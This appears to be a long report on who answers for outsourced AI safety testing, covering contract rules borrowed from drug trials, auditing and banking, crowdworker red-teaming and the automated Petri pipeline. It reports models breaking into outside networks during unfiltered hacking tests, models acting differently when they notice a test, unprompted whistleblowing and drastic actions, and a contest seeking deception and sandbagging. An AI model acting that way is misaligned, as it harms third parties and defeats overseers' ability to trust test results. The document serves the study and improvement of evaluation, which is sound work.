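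A contractor that takes on an obligation must follow the regulations that apply to it and "shall be subject to the same regulatory action as a sponsor" if it fails to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the trials, and its *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 4* requires a sponsor that has transferred obligations to give the agency, in advance, the contractor's name and address, the study concerned and a list of the obligations transferred. FDA officials can inspect and copy the trial records. If an investigator breaks the rules, the sponsor must promptly secure compliance or end that investigator's part in the trial. If the sponsor decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the trials concerned within five working days.

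A weakness of the rule is that the "any or all" obligations a sponsor can transfer include monitoring the trial, so one firm can both run the trial and monitor it. Transferring a regulatory duty also does not settle who pays for an injury. Tseng said that sponsors cannot transfer their potential liability by delegating responsibilities. This is one lawyer's view in a trade newsletter, but it fits section 312.52, which covers obligations to the regulator and does not mention compensation.

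### Audit and banking: responsibility that cannot move

Auditors and banks face a stricter rule. They can give the work to somebody else, but they continue to answer for it.

A company with subsidiaries in twenty countries has one lead auditor, who often relies on local firms to examine the subsidiaries. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), the individual in charge of the audit, the group engagement partner, "remains ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting the standard. The partner has to be involved enough in the local firms' work to judge whether their conclusions are sound, and the lead team must direct and supervise the firms and review their work.

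The IAASB allows the lead team to assign some tasks to others, while taking responsibility for them, but requires the partner or lead team to carry out certain tasks itself. AI developers could make the same distinction. A contractor might build the network and run the test, but a named person at the developer would always decide whether to start a run with the filters off.

The standard also requires the partner to turn down an audit, or withdraw from it, if the company restricts access so severely that the auditor could not give any opinion. If the law forbids that, the partner must do what is possible and then state that there is no opinion. By analogy, a developer that cannot inspect its contractor's network settings should refuse either to run the test or to rely on the result.

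A companion standard applies when an auditor needs knowledge from another field, for example to value an oil reserve. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* (2019) gives the auditor sole responsibility for the audit opinion, and that responsibility "is not reduced" by the use of an expert. The auditor must assess the expert's competence and objectivity, agree with the expert on their respective roles, in writing when appropriate, and examine the expert's assumptions, methods and source data. If the work is inadequate, the auditor must agree with the expert on further work or carry out additional procedures.

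The FRC bars auditors from referring to an expert's work in a clean audit report unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the auditor must add that the reference does not reduce the auditor's own responsibility. Under a similar rule, Meta could not have cited only "a misconfiguration by Irregular". It would also have had to explain how it had assessed Irregular's work before relying on it.

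Written rules take time to change habits, even in a profession with strong regulators, such as auditing. In *Group auditing*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a course teacher suggests that technical teams at mid-sized firms know the guidance on the revised group auditing standard, but that it is slow to reach front-line staff.

The banking rule is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology services "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations. Article 26 covers threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems. When such a test includes an outside supplier's systems, the financial firm remains fully responsible for complying with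 the regulation.

Several banks that share a supplier may also test it together, with one designated bank directing the test. An authority gives them an attestation if the test met the requirements, but each bank remains fully responsible for the test's impact. This arrangement comes closest to that of AI developers that use the same contractor's environment.

Article 27 limits whom a bank may hire. Testers must be of the highest suitability and reputability, show specific expertise, and either hold accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct. They must also provide independent assurance that they manage the test's risks soundly, and be fully covered by relevant professional indemnity insurance, including for misconduct and negligence. Under the European Commission's 2025 rules, an external testing firm must provide at least five references, and its team must include a manager with at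 least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The active phase of a test should last at least 12 weeks. Irregular's two or three days are not directly comparable, because an AI model works much faster than a human team, but people still need time to check a network and read the logs.

The drug rule and the banking rule would work best together. With only the drug rule, a developer could transfer every duty to a small firm by contract and then disclaim responsibility. The banking rule prevents this by keeping the developer answerable to the regulator, but on its own it gives the contractor less reason to be careful. A sensible agreement would list which firm performs each task, make the contractor answer for the tasks it accepts, and leave the developer answerable for the test as a whole. The developer is better placed to take that overall responsibility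 because it decides whether the test happens, switches off the filters, and knows the most about the model.

### One unassigned check

Section 312.52 can only assign duties that already exist, and the FDA's regulations set out a sponsor's duties at length. To apply the rule to an AI test, suppose a regulation required every developer to make sure that a hacking test is offline before the filters are turned off. Whether the developer or the contractor was responsible for that duty would then depend on the terms of the contract.

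| Wording of the contract | Who holds the check under the drug rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about isolation | Developer | No document transfers the duty |
| The contractor will provide an isolated environment | Developer, most likely | The contractor has agreed to build the network, and the sentence does not describe checking it |
| Before each run, the contractor will test whether any machine can reach the internet and send the developer the result | Contractor | The document describes this duty |
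| The contractor assumes all of the developer's obligations | Contractor | A general statement is enough when every duty moves |

The second wording is the most likely to cause a dispute. The contractor's lawyers would say that it promised a product and never agreed to inspect it. The developer's lawyers would reply that nobody can provide an isolated network without checking that it is isolated. The drug rule favours the contractor here, because the document has to describe each obligation it transfers. A developer that knows this in advance has a strong reason to insist on the third wording. Once the contractor has accepted that wording, it can no longer say that it thought the developer was checking.

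The last wording is dangerous because one sentence would shift responsibility for the check, the monitoring and everything else to a contractor that may have only a few dozen employees. The audit and banking rules would prevent this, since the developer would be responsible for the check under all four wordings, whoever carried it out.

The comparison with drug trials fails in several respects. AI testing has no licensing authority to receive the list of transferred duties, let the test begin, inspect the records or bar a contractor that breaks the rules. Two firms can copy section 312.52 into their agreement, but only they can enforce it, and both may prefer to keep quiet after an embarrassing failure. There is also no agreed list of a developer's duties for the default rule to apply to. If no rule requires anyone to check the network, a clause that leaves unassigned duties with the developer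 does not oblige the developer to check it.

Drug trials also follow a written protocol, which an investigator may normally change only after notifying the sponsor. AI testers have few settled protocols, and a contractor may change the test harness between runs. A list of duties that was complete in January can lack an important one by June, for example if the contractor has added a software registry with its own route to the internet.

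The people at risk are different too. Trial participants normally give informed consent, and an ethics board reviews the study beforehand. A bank that commissions a penetration test puts its own live systems at risk, so it has a strong reason to hire careful testers. The company whose web domain happened to match Irregular's fictional target had not agreed to the test and did not know it was happening. When the likely victims are outside the contract, neither party to it bears all the harm that a vague clause can cause.

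### Asking months later

A contractor may discover a fault long after the job has ended. Anthropic found its fourth incident at least six months after the run. An ordinary incident clause may not help the contractor's other customers much, because most such clauses, according to the SC Media columnist, cover a single engagement. Under such a clause, the contractor has to tell a client if that client's data or passwords leaked, or if the client's test caused an unauthorised action. A second client whose tests ran on the same faulty network has no right to be told about the fault.

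The columnist proposes two further contract terms. The first would require a contractor that finds a serious fault in a shared system to tell every client whose runs passed through it, no matter whose test exposed the problem. The second would give a client the right to ask the contractor which of the client's past runs had used the faulty configuration.

Suppose that a contractor discovers in September that version 14 of its harness, in use from May 3 to June 20, allowed machines to reach the internet. A client whose tests ran on May 10 asks about them. The contractor searches its records for version 14, gives the client the identifiers of the affected runs, and reports whether they sent any traffic outside, which evidence it has examined and which is missing. It tells a client whose runs all used version 13 that none of them were affected. To keep every small bug from becoming an incident,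 the columnist would limit the trigger to material faults in a configuration, harness or shared service that the client's own runs had used.

This search takes minutes if the contractor recorded the right things at the time, but otherwise it may be impossible. The columnist says the usual obstacles are that the logs have expired, that the team that ran the test never saw the version numbers because another team maintains the harness, or that somebody changed a setting without recording which jobs used the new setting.

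The remedy is a run record, a short dated entry for every run. The columnist borrows the idea from change management, the practice by which software teams can find out months later which version was running, which configuration applied, who approved it and what had changed. The column's own list of fields leaves out the approver and the changes, although accountability depends on both. A complete record for one invented run might look like this:

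| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and date | Run 0417, May 10 |
| Harness and environment version | Harness 14, network build 6 |
| Network access in effect | Outside address reachable from machine 3 |
| Permitted targets | Five internal addresses |
| Model and safeguards | Unreleased model, hacking filters off |
| Shared or separate systems | Software registry shared with other clients |
| Approver | Named duty officer at the contractor, named safety lead at the developer |
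| Changes since the previous run | New software registry added |
| Location of the evidence | Transcript and network log, archive 22 |

The third row needs the most care. The columnist asks for the effective policy, which means what the network really permitted. A contractor that copied the intended setting into the record would have written "no internet access" for the 2026 tests, and a search months later would have missed every faulty run. To fill in the field honestly, somebody has to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the run begins. Nobody adequately made that check in 2026. If somebody had, the approver would have known that the environment could reach the internet before the filters were turned off.

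A right to inspect the contractor's test records has to come with a period for which the contractor must keep them. Drug sponsors must keep their records for two years after the FDA approves the product or, if it does not, for two years after they stop supplying the drug for trials and tell the FDA. A similar period for AI tests could start on the day the developer withdraws the model. Each client would need to see only its own runs, so the contractor would not have to reveal who else had used the system. Under Article 30 of DORA, a bank has extensive rights to inspect a supplier of critical services, but the two can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights.

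The columnist does not name any contractor that has accepted a retrospective right. Such a right would also have done little for the largest customers in 2026, because Irregular told OpenAI about the problem two days after hearing of it from Anthropic. Smaller clients with less influence over a contractor would gain more. The right would not help anyone discover a fault, and the companies the models broke into could not invoke it because they had not signed the contract.

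### Naming the evaluator and the party that answers

Outsiders need a public document that names who tested a model and whom to contact about a problem. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard summary of a model's test results. The paper reviews 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and sorts the shortcomings into three groups: results that others cannot reproduce, that readers cannot find or understand, and that nobody can effectively challenge.

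Dhar and colleagues propose a two-part remedy for the last problem. If an outside organisation has assessed a model's risks, the card should name it and link to its assessment of the exact version tested, because the developer may change the model between the test and the release. The card should also come with a procedure for disputing its claims, including a form for submitting a challenge and the name of the team that has to respond. They want developers to publish the criteria and deadlines for handling challenges, and to correct the report or test again when a challenge proves right.

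On the sample cards they filled in for two small open models, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, every field about third-party assessment reads "N.A.". This may only mean that nobody had commissioned an outside assessment of those models, and it is weak evidence about the large developers that hire evaluation contractors. But readers can see when a card's field for the evaluator's name is blank, while they may not notice that an ordinary report leaves the name out.

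The proposal differs from the audit rule that keeps the expert's name out of a clean report because the two rules suit different jobs. An auditor's expert supplies evidence for somebody else's opinion, and naming the expert could make readers think the two share responsibility. An outside assessor gives its own conclusion, so readers need to know whose it is. An evaluation contractor that builds a network and returns scores is closer to the expert. A developer could therefore name the contractor on the card, as Dhar and colleagues would presumably want, and add a statement, modeled on the audit standard, that the developer still answers for the result.

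The card also has gaps for delegated testing. The sample cards have no field for the firm that built the environment or for the harness version. The procedure for challenges covers disputes about a report's claims, so it doesn't help a company that finds a strange intruder in its database and needs to know whether a test was running that day. The developer could easily add a contact for such questions. The contract would also have to let the card name the contractor, since a confidentiality clause that prevents this would leave the card incomplete.

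### Indemnity, insurance and small evaluators

An indemnity moves money between the two firms after the event. If a hacked company wins compensation from the developer, and the contractor has promised to cover losses from faults in its network, the developer can recover the sum from the contractor. The contractor may want a similar promise from the developer, which trained the model and switched off the filters. Having each firm cover what it controls seems fair but is hard to apply to the 2026 break-ins, which required both an open network and a model that would attack what it found there. Lawyers could argue for years about the proportions. Agreeing the split in advance avoids that argument, although it will sometimes make the wrong firm pay.

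A contractor's promise is also worth no more than the contractor can pay, which is why DORA requires banks' testers to carry insurance. But a policy might not pay out for an unplanned break-in by an AI model. Insurers have asked to exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to let them. If governments allow these exclusions, a contractor could satisfy an insurance clause with a policy that does not cover such a break-in.

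Small evaluators will find these terms hardest to meet. A new nonprofit cannot supply five references from earlier assignments, and hardly anyone has five years' experience testing models that can hack without help. Legal fees, insurance premiums and inspections by every client cost a team of six nearly as much as a firm of six hundred. Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, to grow rapidly without losing quality, and demanding contracts would hinder that growth.

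Shutting out small evaluators could also make testing less safe. If only two or three contractors can meet the terms, more developers will depend on the same environment, and one network left open will affect all of them. Article 29 of DORA requires banks to consider this danger, including how easily they could replace a supplier, before relying on that supplier for critical services.

The EU's rules lighten the burden in some ways. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who lack the required references, experience or insurance if it takes and records measures against the added risk. The Commission expects the bank to show first that no fully qualified provider was available. The exception for insurance is doubtful because Article 27 of DORA itself requires cover and has no such exception. Very small banks may also agree to have an independent inspector, appointed by the supplier,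 examine the supplier on their behalf. Evaluators could adapt that idea so that one inspection serves all their clients. Under Article 30, banks and suppliers must also consider using standard clauses from public authorities, and similar clauses for AI tests would spare a small nonprofit much of the cost of negotiating.

The objection is strong against insurance, references and unlimited indemnities, but weak against run records and notice of faults. Software can write most of a run record automatically, and a contractor that cannot say which network a test used should not be running hacking tests, whatever its size. The expensive terms should depend on how dangerous the test is. A biology nonprofit that puts written questions to a model through its ordinary interface is very unlikely to break into a stranger's database, so it needs neither a kill switch nor a large insurance policy. Three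 people running an unfiltered hacking model can do as much harm as a large company, so exempting contractors with few employees would exempt some of the riskiest work.

When a small group is the best choice for a dangerous test, the developer can host the environment itself or pay for the insurance. This puts the cost on the party that wanted the test, but makes the group more dependent on the company whose model it is examining. Brundage and colleagues also propose safe harbours to protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided this protection leaves no liability gap. A small evaluator may deserve relief from a ruinous claim, but unless the developer takes over the debt, any company the model broke into will bear the loss.

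## Tests carried out by contract workers and non-specialists

Firms that sign testing contracts often pass the work on to people who have never seen the contract. Hourly staff, freelancers and volunteers do much of the testing by hand, either attacking a model with prompts or judging its answers. They usually have little say over what they test, and some work on subjects they know little about.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drew on 26 interviews and on observation of three public red-teaming events. They found that most exercises follow the same four steps. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the model, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results to fix that model and test later ones. A company that pays for the work adds hiring and quality checks. The decisions typically divide like this:

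| Step | What the tester decides | What others decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Whether to take the job | Qualifications, pay, length of the contract |
| Instructions | How to read an unclear point | Which harms to look for, what counts as a failure, which tasks the tester may skip |
| Writing attacks | Wording, tactics, when to give up | Model version, filters, time allowed |
| Rating outputs | The score for each answer | The scale, and which answers the tester sees |
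| Quality checks | Almost nothing | The answer key, the required accuracy, the penalty for missing it |
| Aggregation | Nothing | How to combine the scores, which to discard, what to report |

Testers who write attacks have the most freedom. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that a red-teamer may have to play a harasser or a terrorist, invent a plan such a person might use, and then judge whether the model's output is harmful. The character can also be innocent, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

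In an early project, Anthropic told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and had the same workers assess its answers. This gave the workers unusual discretion, but if one mistook a useless answer for a dangerous one, the score would include that mistake.

### Red-teaming as a job

Gillespie and his three co-authors work at Microsoft Research. Their essay has no sample of its own and argues largely from the history of content moderation, the work of removing violent or abusive posts from social media. Many platforms first gave this work to their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Later the platforms relied on outsourced staff with fewer protections. Gillespie and colleagues see red-teaming following the same pattern.

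AI companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content, but they rarely explain what values they use to decide what is harmful, or whether their testers are the right people to judge. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the departments that police abuse on online platforms. Experts from these fields may well overlook a harm that a doctor or a social worker would notice.

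The essay contrasts the working conditions of employees and outsourced staff. Employees have more secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and confidentiality agreements can keep them from raising concerns in public. When a company splits the work into small pieces across a global workforce, tracing who did what and protecting the workers become harder.

The evidence is strongest on psychological harm, though most of it concerns content moderators. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and several have sued their employers. Red-teamers also have to invent the abuse themselves, which can cause moral injury, or distress at having acted against one's own moral code. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical research on red-teamers, but cite one study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar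 psychological challenges. The danger is therefore plausible for people who test a model for child abuse material, and probably slight for people who try to make it hack a fictional company.

### The GlobalLogic raters

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, employs people in the United States to rate and rewrite the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot. Goreja (2025) reports that Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees in 2023, including writers and teachers. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that they earned at least $20 an hour, while generalists started at $16. Staffing agencies supplied more raters, who earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

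Many of these raters are specialists in something, so the difficulty is matching each question to a rater who knows the subject. GlobalLogic's guidelines used to tell raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics, but TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google had changed the rule. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to judge the parts they understood and note what they did not know. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor responded by asking whether the point of skipping was to give the task to someone better.

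Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) found this largely believable but doubted it would satisfy everyone.

Google's defence works for layout and tone, which anyone can judge. It is weaker for accuracy, because averaging cancels out raters' individual mistakes but not the ones they share. Suppose Gemini gives a clear, polite answer about a medicine but misplaces the decimal point in the dose. Twenty raters without medical training may all like the answer, which would produce a high average score. Their notes about lacking expertise help only if whoever combines the scores excludes those ratings, and Google did not address this in its statement.

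Most of this work checks product quality rather than safety. A company improving a chatbot can reasonably look at the average answer. In a safety test, one answer that would really help somebody make a weapon matters more than a thousand harmless ones, and an average would hide it. The reports on the December instruction do not suggest that GlobalLogic's raters decided whether any model was safe to release.

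Some of the raters, however, did work closely related to safety. Rachael Sawyer, whom an agency had placed at GlobalLogic, helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. Fraizer writes that she received a waiver acknowledging that the work could endanger her mental health. She did not sign it, GlobalLogic seems not to have pursued the matter, and her working conditions stayed the same.

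GlobalLogic's content moderators also had to maintain 97% accuracy, while the company forbade them to ask each other too many questions. Accuracy is measured against answers that somebody else has already decided are right, so a moderator who knows the subject better than that person will be marked wrong where they disagree. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, also lists complaints about unclear metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. The union is trying to organise these workers, so it has an interest in the findings.

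Raters who complained ran a risk. In January 2025 Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, helped circulate a union survey about pay and conditions to 1,800 colleagues. Two weeks later GlobalLogic restricted the use of its internal social channels. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. The following Monday he received a reply at 8:59 am and lost his job by 1 pm. The union brought a case before the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right to organise. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reports the union's claim that GlobalLogic created the policy because Levario had raised the issue of pay, then fired him under it. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. The dispute was about pay, not the quality of the ratings, but it is unlikely to have encouraged colleagues to raise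 doubts about their instructions.

By May 2025, after lay-offs, GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters. That summer Google's outsourcing firms cut more than 200 workers without warning, most of them at GlobalLogic. Thubron writes in *Google lays off 200 AI contractors without warning amid worker disputes* that some heard the project was in a "ramp-down", while others suspected retaliation. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic might use its raters to train an automatic replacement. AFP reports almost 250 cuts in September, but is probably describing the same ones.

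Google has consistently said that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employ the raters, that those firms are responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. This leaves open who answers for a bad rating when a historian has to judge a question about chemistry. TechCrunch reported that the instruction to rate such questions came from Google, so Google should answer for its effect on the results.

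On April 8, 2026, the NLRB rejected Google's position in a case about another contractor, ruling that Google was a joint employer of writers and designers at Accenture Flex and had to bargain with their union. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling allows it to contest its status in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). The decision does not cover GlobalLogic.

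In that case, according to SHRM's *Google Will Appeal NLRB Joint Employer Ruling*, Google argued that it no longer maintained wage or benefit standards for Accenture Flex's staff, and so no longer had the control that made it an employer. The board refused to reopen the question because Google had raised it too late. If the argument succeeds elsewhere, developers will have a legal reason not to set such standards for the people who test their models.

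### When a non-specialist is the right tester

After a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that testers' expertise may not match the goals of an exercise, and that testers may not represent the people the test is about, "whether that be ordinary users or highly skilled malicious actors". On this view an expert is not always a better tester than an amateur, since a security engineer is a poor stand-in for a lonely teenager.

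Non-specialists are well suited to testing ordinary use because there are many of them and they phrase things as ordinary users do. They may also know things that no security team knows, for example that a harmless-looking word is an insult in their town. At DEF CON 2023, a hacking conference, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make the largest language models produce harmful content. The organisers had removed enough technical barriers for novices, and even children, to take part. Gillespie and colleagues say the event showed that organisers can assemble a wider range of people than most companies have on their own red teams. The size and variety of the group do not by themselves show that its findings were better.

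Public exercises are limited by how companies run them. Singh and colleagues observe that members of the public can test systems only after they are built, and have no direct part in shaping those still in development. Volunteers also depend on the companies for access and on the companies' goodwill to act on the findings. Asking people from marginalised groups to explain their mistreatment to a company, often without pay, can easily become exploitative.

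A prize can attract more skilled volunteers, but the sponsor still decides what wins. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in a public contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone could download and modify. It wanted new vulnerabilities, such as strategic deception or sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the contest but noted that it was unclear which flaws were already known or had been addressed. An entrant could therefore find a serious problem and win nothing because it was already known. OpenAI also could not recall copies that people had downloaded, so a discovery could improve later versions without removing the flaw from copies already in use.

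Tests for biology and hacking risks need specialists. A volunteer who persuades a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus cannot tell whether the method would work, so the result may be a false alarm. Worse, a volunteer may dismiss the one correct and dangerous detail in a dull answer. CSET stresses that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but never that none exists. A failed attack by an amateur is particularly weak evidence of what a trained attacker could do.

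One exception is testing how much a model would help a beginner do harm. Researchers need beginners as participants for this, but they also need a specialist to judge whether those beginners succeeded.

Singh and colleagues add that military and cybersecurity red teams often examine the organisation around a system as well as the system itself, whereas AI red teams mostly type prompts. Prompting, whether by specialists or amateurs, would not have revealed that Irregular and Anthropic had left a network check undone.

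### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas blaming this person protects the reputation of the system and its designers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators thought a valve had closed because of an indicator that showed only that the command to close it had been sent, yet they received much of the blame.

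The idea only partly fits a rater. Raters have very little control, but the public does not blame them when Gemini gives a bad answer, because hardly anybody knows they exist. Inside the company, though, they are blamed when they miss the accuracy target. A rater may lose work over errors that the instructions made likely, and the record will show the errors as one person's poor performance.

A junior engineer at an evaluation contractor seems more likely to be blamed, since a wrong setting is easy to trace to whoever typed it. Phrases such as "human oversight" and "a misconfiguration" point towards such a person. In 2026, however, nobody publicly blamed an individual engineer. Meta blamed Irregular, which does not fit Elish's description either, because it had considerable control over the environment.

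The concept can also excuse too much if it covers everyone with a low rank. Thompson's test separates the cases better because it depends on whether a person contributed to the outcome and could have done otherwise. An engineer who had a checklist and skipped the line about internet access could have done otherwise. If the contractor provided no checklist and allowed two days for the whole job, most of the fault lies with the manager who set those terms. A rater who follows an order to judge an unfamiliar subject, and notes that it is unfamiliar, has done everything the job permits.

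### Norms for assigning and signing the work

Most of the remedies cost little compared with training a model. Before a test starts, the developer and contractor should state what knowledge or experience each task requires. The requirement could be fluency in Hausa for a test of insults in that language, or several years of laboratory work for a test on viruses. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models already asks for qualified evaluation teams, but a qualified team can still give a task to a member who lacks the expertise for it.

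Testers also need the right to decline a task without losing pay. They might then skip the hardest prompts, leaving gaps where the model most needs testing. GlobalLogic's old rule had this weakness unless somebody passed the skipped prompts to a better-qualified rater. The contractor should therefore reassign every declined task and report how many remained undone.

A specialist should then reread the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. This costs much less than rereading everything, which would defeat the purpose of hiring a crowd. Suppose non-specialists review 2,000 answers about chemistry, mark 40 as dangerous and pass the rest. A chemist reads the 40 and a random 100 of the 1,960 that passed. If 3% of the passed answers are dangerous, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% are dangerous, or roughly 20 answers, the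 chance falls to about 63%, so the chemist will miss all of them more than a third of the time. For the most serious harms, a specialist should do the first reading as well.

Confidentiality agreements should let testers report faults, such as bad instructions, directly to the developer without going through their own managers. This reveals no secrets, since the developer already knows its own model. When the developer wrote the bad instruction, testers also need permission to report it to an outside assessor or a regulator. US labour law protects employees who discuss pay and working conditions together, but it may not protect an employee who reports that a test is badly designed.

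Gillespie and colleagues list measures to protect testers' mental health, including content warnings, breaks, opt-outs and a choice of topics. An association of Kenyan data labellers wants a code of conduct guaranteeing breaks, psychological support, fair pay and freedom of association. Offering a therapist is not enough if seeing one makes a tester fall behind on a quota. The organisers of the DEF CON event took it as a sign of safety that nobody had used the on-call therapists, but Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help without asking for it. They are also wary of employers monitoring testers' moods, because this can turn into surveillance.

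Finally, a named supervisor who understands the subject should sign each finding, as the partner in charge signs an audit. The signature would confirm that the testers were competent for their tasks, and the finding would list the tasks they declined and any disagreement between them and the specialist. The developer would then know whom to question, and a rater's honest mistake would not be treated as the whole explanation. A supervisor who cannot change the instructions, extend the deadline or refuse to sign would take the blame in the rater's place for failures they had little power to prevent.

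## Tests that models write, run and grade

GlobalLogic's raters may have been training models to replace them. In safety testing, models already do much of a rater's job. One model acts out a situation, the model under test responds, and a third model grades the response. People decide what the pipeline looks for and usually read only a fraction of its output.

### Petri, from scenario to summary

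Petri is a free tool that automates most of a behavioural test. Anthropic's post introducing it, *Petri* (2025), describes an experiment that took more than an afternoon to build by hand and about 15 minutes to recreate with the tool.

To test, for example, whether a model working inside a company would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, a researcher starts with a seed instruction, a short description in plain English of the scenario, the tools available and the approach to take. The seed might describe a company that is hiding a crime, with the evidence deep in a folder of memos. Anthropic found that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations on one that a person has written. The tool's first version came with 111 seeds. A behaviour that nobody writes a seed for is unlikely to appear in the results.

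A careless seed can also reveal that the conversation is a test. In one of Anthropic's examples, the messages carried dates from 2024, so a model trained on later material could tell that the conversation wasn't live. A model that notices a test may behave better than it normally would. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers revised the seeds by hand and added a filter that checks each message before the model under test sees it. The rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the temptations were now so well hidden that some models missed or ignored them. The researchers found this explanation by reading the transcripts, and someone who saw only the scores would have mistaken the change for restraint.

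The auditor, a second model, conducts the test. It writes the managers' messages and invents the company's software and its output. It can also roll the conversation back to try another approach, or write the opening words of the tested model's reply. People choose which model to use as auditor, what standing instructions it gets and how many runs to pay for. Early auditors tended either to give up after one setback or to pressure the tested model into misbehaving. In the whistleblowing tests, the auditor sometimes asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" These tested whether the model would respond to a hint, but the researchers wanted to know what it would do unprompted. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the model under test about 10% of the time.

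The judge, a third model, then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user. The researcher can rewrite the scales and choose the judge, and both choices affect the result. Judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even though the written definition excluded it, apparently because something else in it seemed worth reporting. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect consistency. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misalignment than other judges did. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had judges from three companies score every transcript.

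Researchers then read the transcripts that score above some threshold. In its whistleblowing study, Anthropic counted only those that scored 9 or 10. This excludes doubtful cases, but also any real case that the judge scored below 9. Reading the transcripts gave Anthropic's researchers the idea of testing whether models would report a company that had done nothing wrong, and some did try to report one for pouring clean water into the ocean. The models may have been playing a part in a story, which a high whistleblowing score would not have revealed.

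The judge also writes a summary for whoever makes the decision. It has to quote the relevant passages first and work from those, which substantially reduced the number of invented details. The decision-maker can still mistake a score for a real-world rate. A model's average score depends on how many of the seeds were designed to provoke the behaviour, so whoever signs the conclusion needs to know that it is useful for comparing models but means little alone. Anthropic says that Petri is no substitute for careful human review.

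Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that others would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. These changes make the software more independent, but a developer that uses Petri on its own model still picks the seeds, the judge and the threshold.

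### How far to trust an automated grader

Testers normally validate a grader by having people label a sample of the same transcripts and counting how often the two agree, but high agreement can mean very little. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes one author's review of records of AI agents at work, done partly to check a detector that reported whether an agent had verified its answer. The reviewer said no in 75 of 81 cases, so a program that always said no would have agreed 93% of the time without detecting anything.

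Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The formula is κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed share of agreement and c is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement scores 1. The program that always answers no scores 0, and the real detector scored 0.29, which the paper calls only fair.

The same review was also weak because the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, in 67 of 90 cases, confirmed all of them in one step instead of answering each question separately. The grader for correct answers agreed with the reviewer 67 times out of 67, but all of those agreements came from one-step confirmations.

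Some model graders do well under stricter checks. For *Is it my preference?* (2026), two people independently labelled 235 items and a third settled their disagreements. The model's labels matched the final labels 88 to 90% of the time (kappa 0.69 to 0.80), which is close to how often the two people agreed. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), models and people gave exactly the same safety score on a five-point scale in about 85 to 87% of cases, though the sample had only 80 examples.

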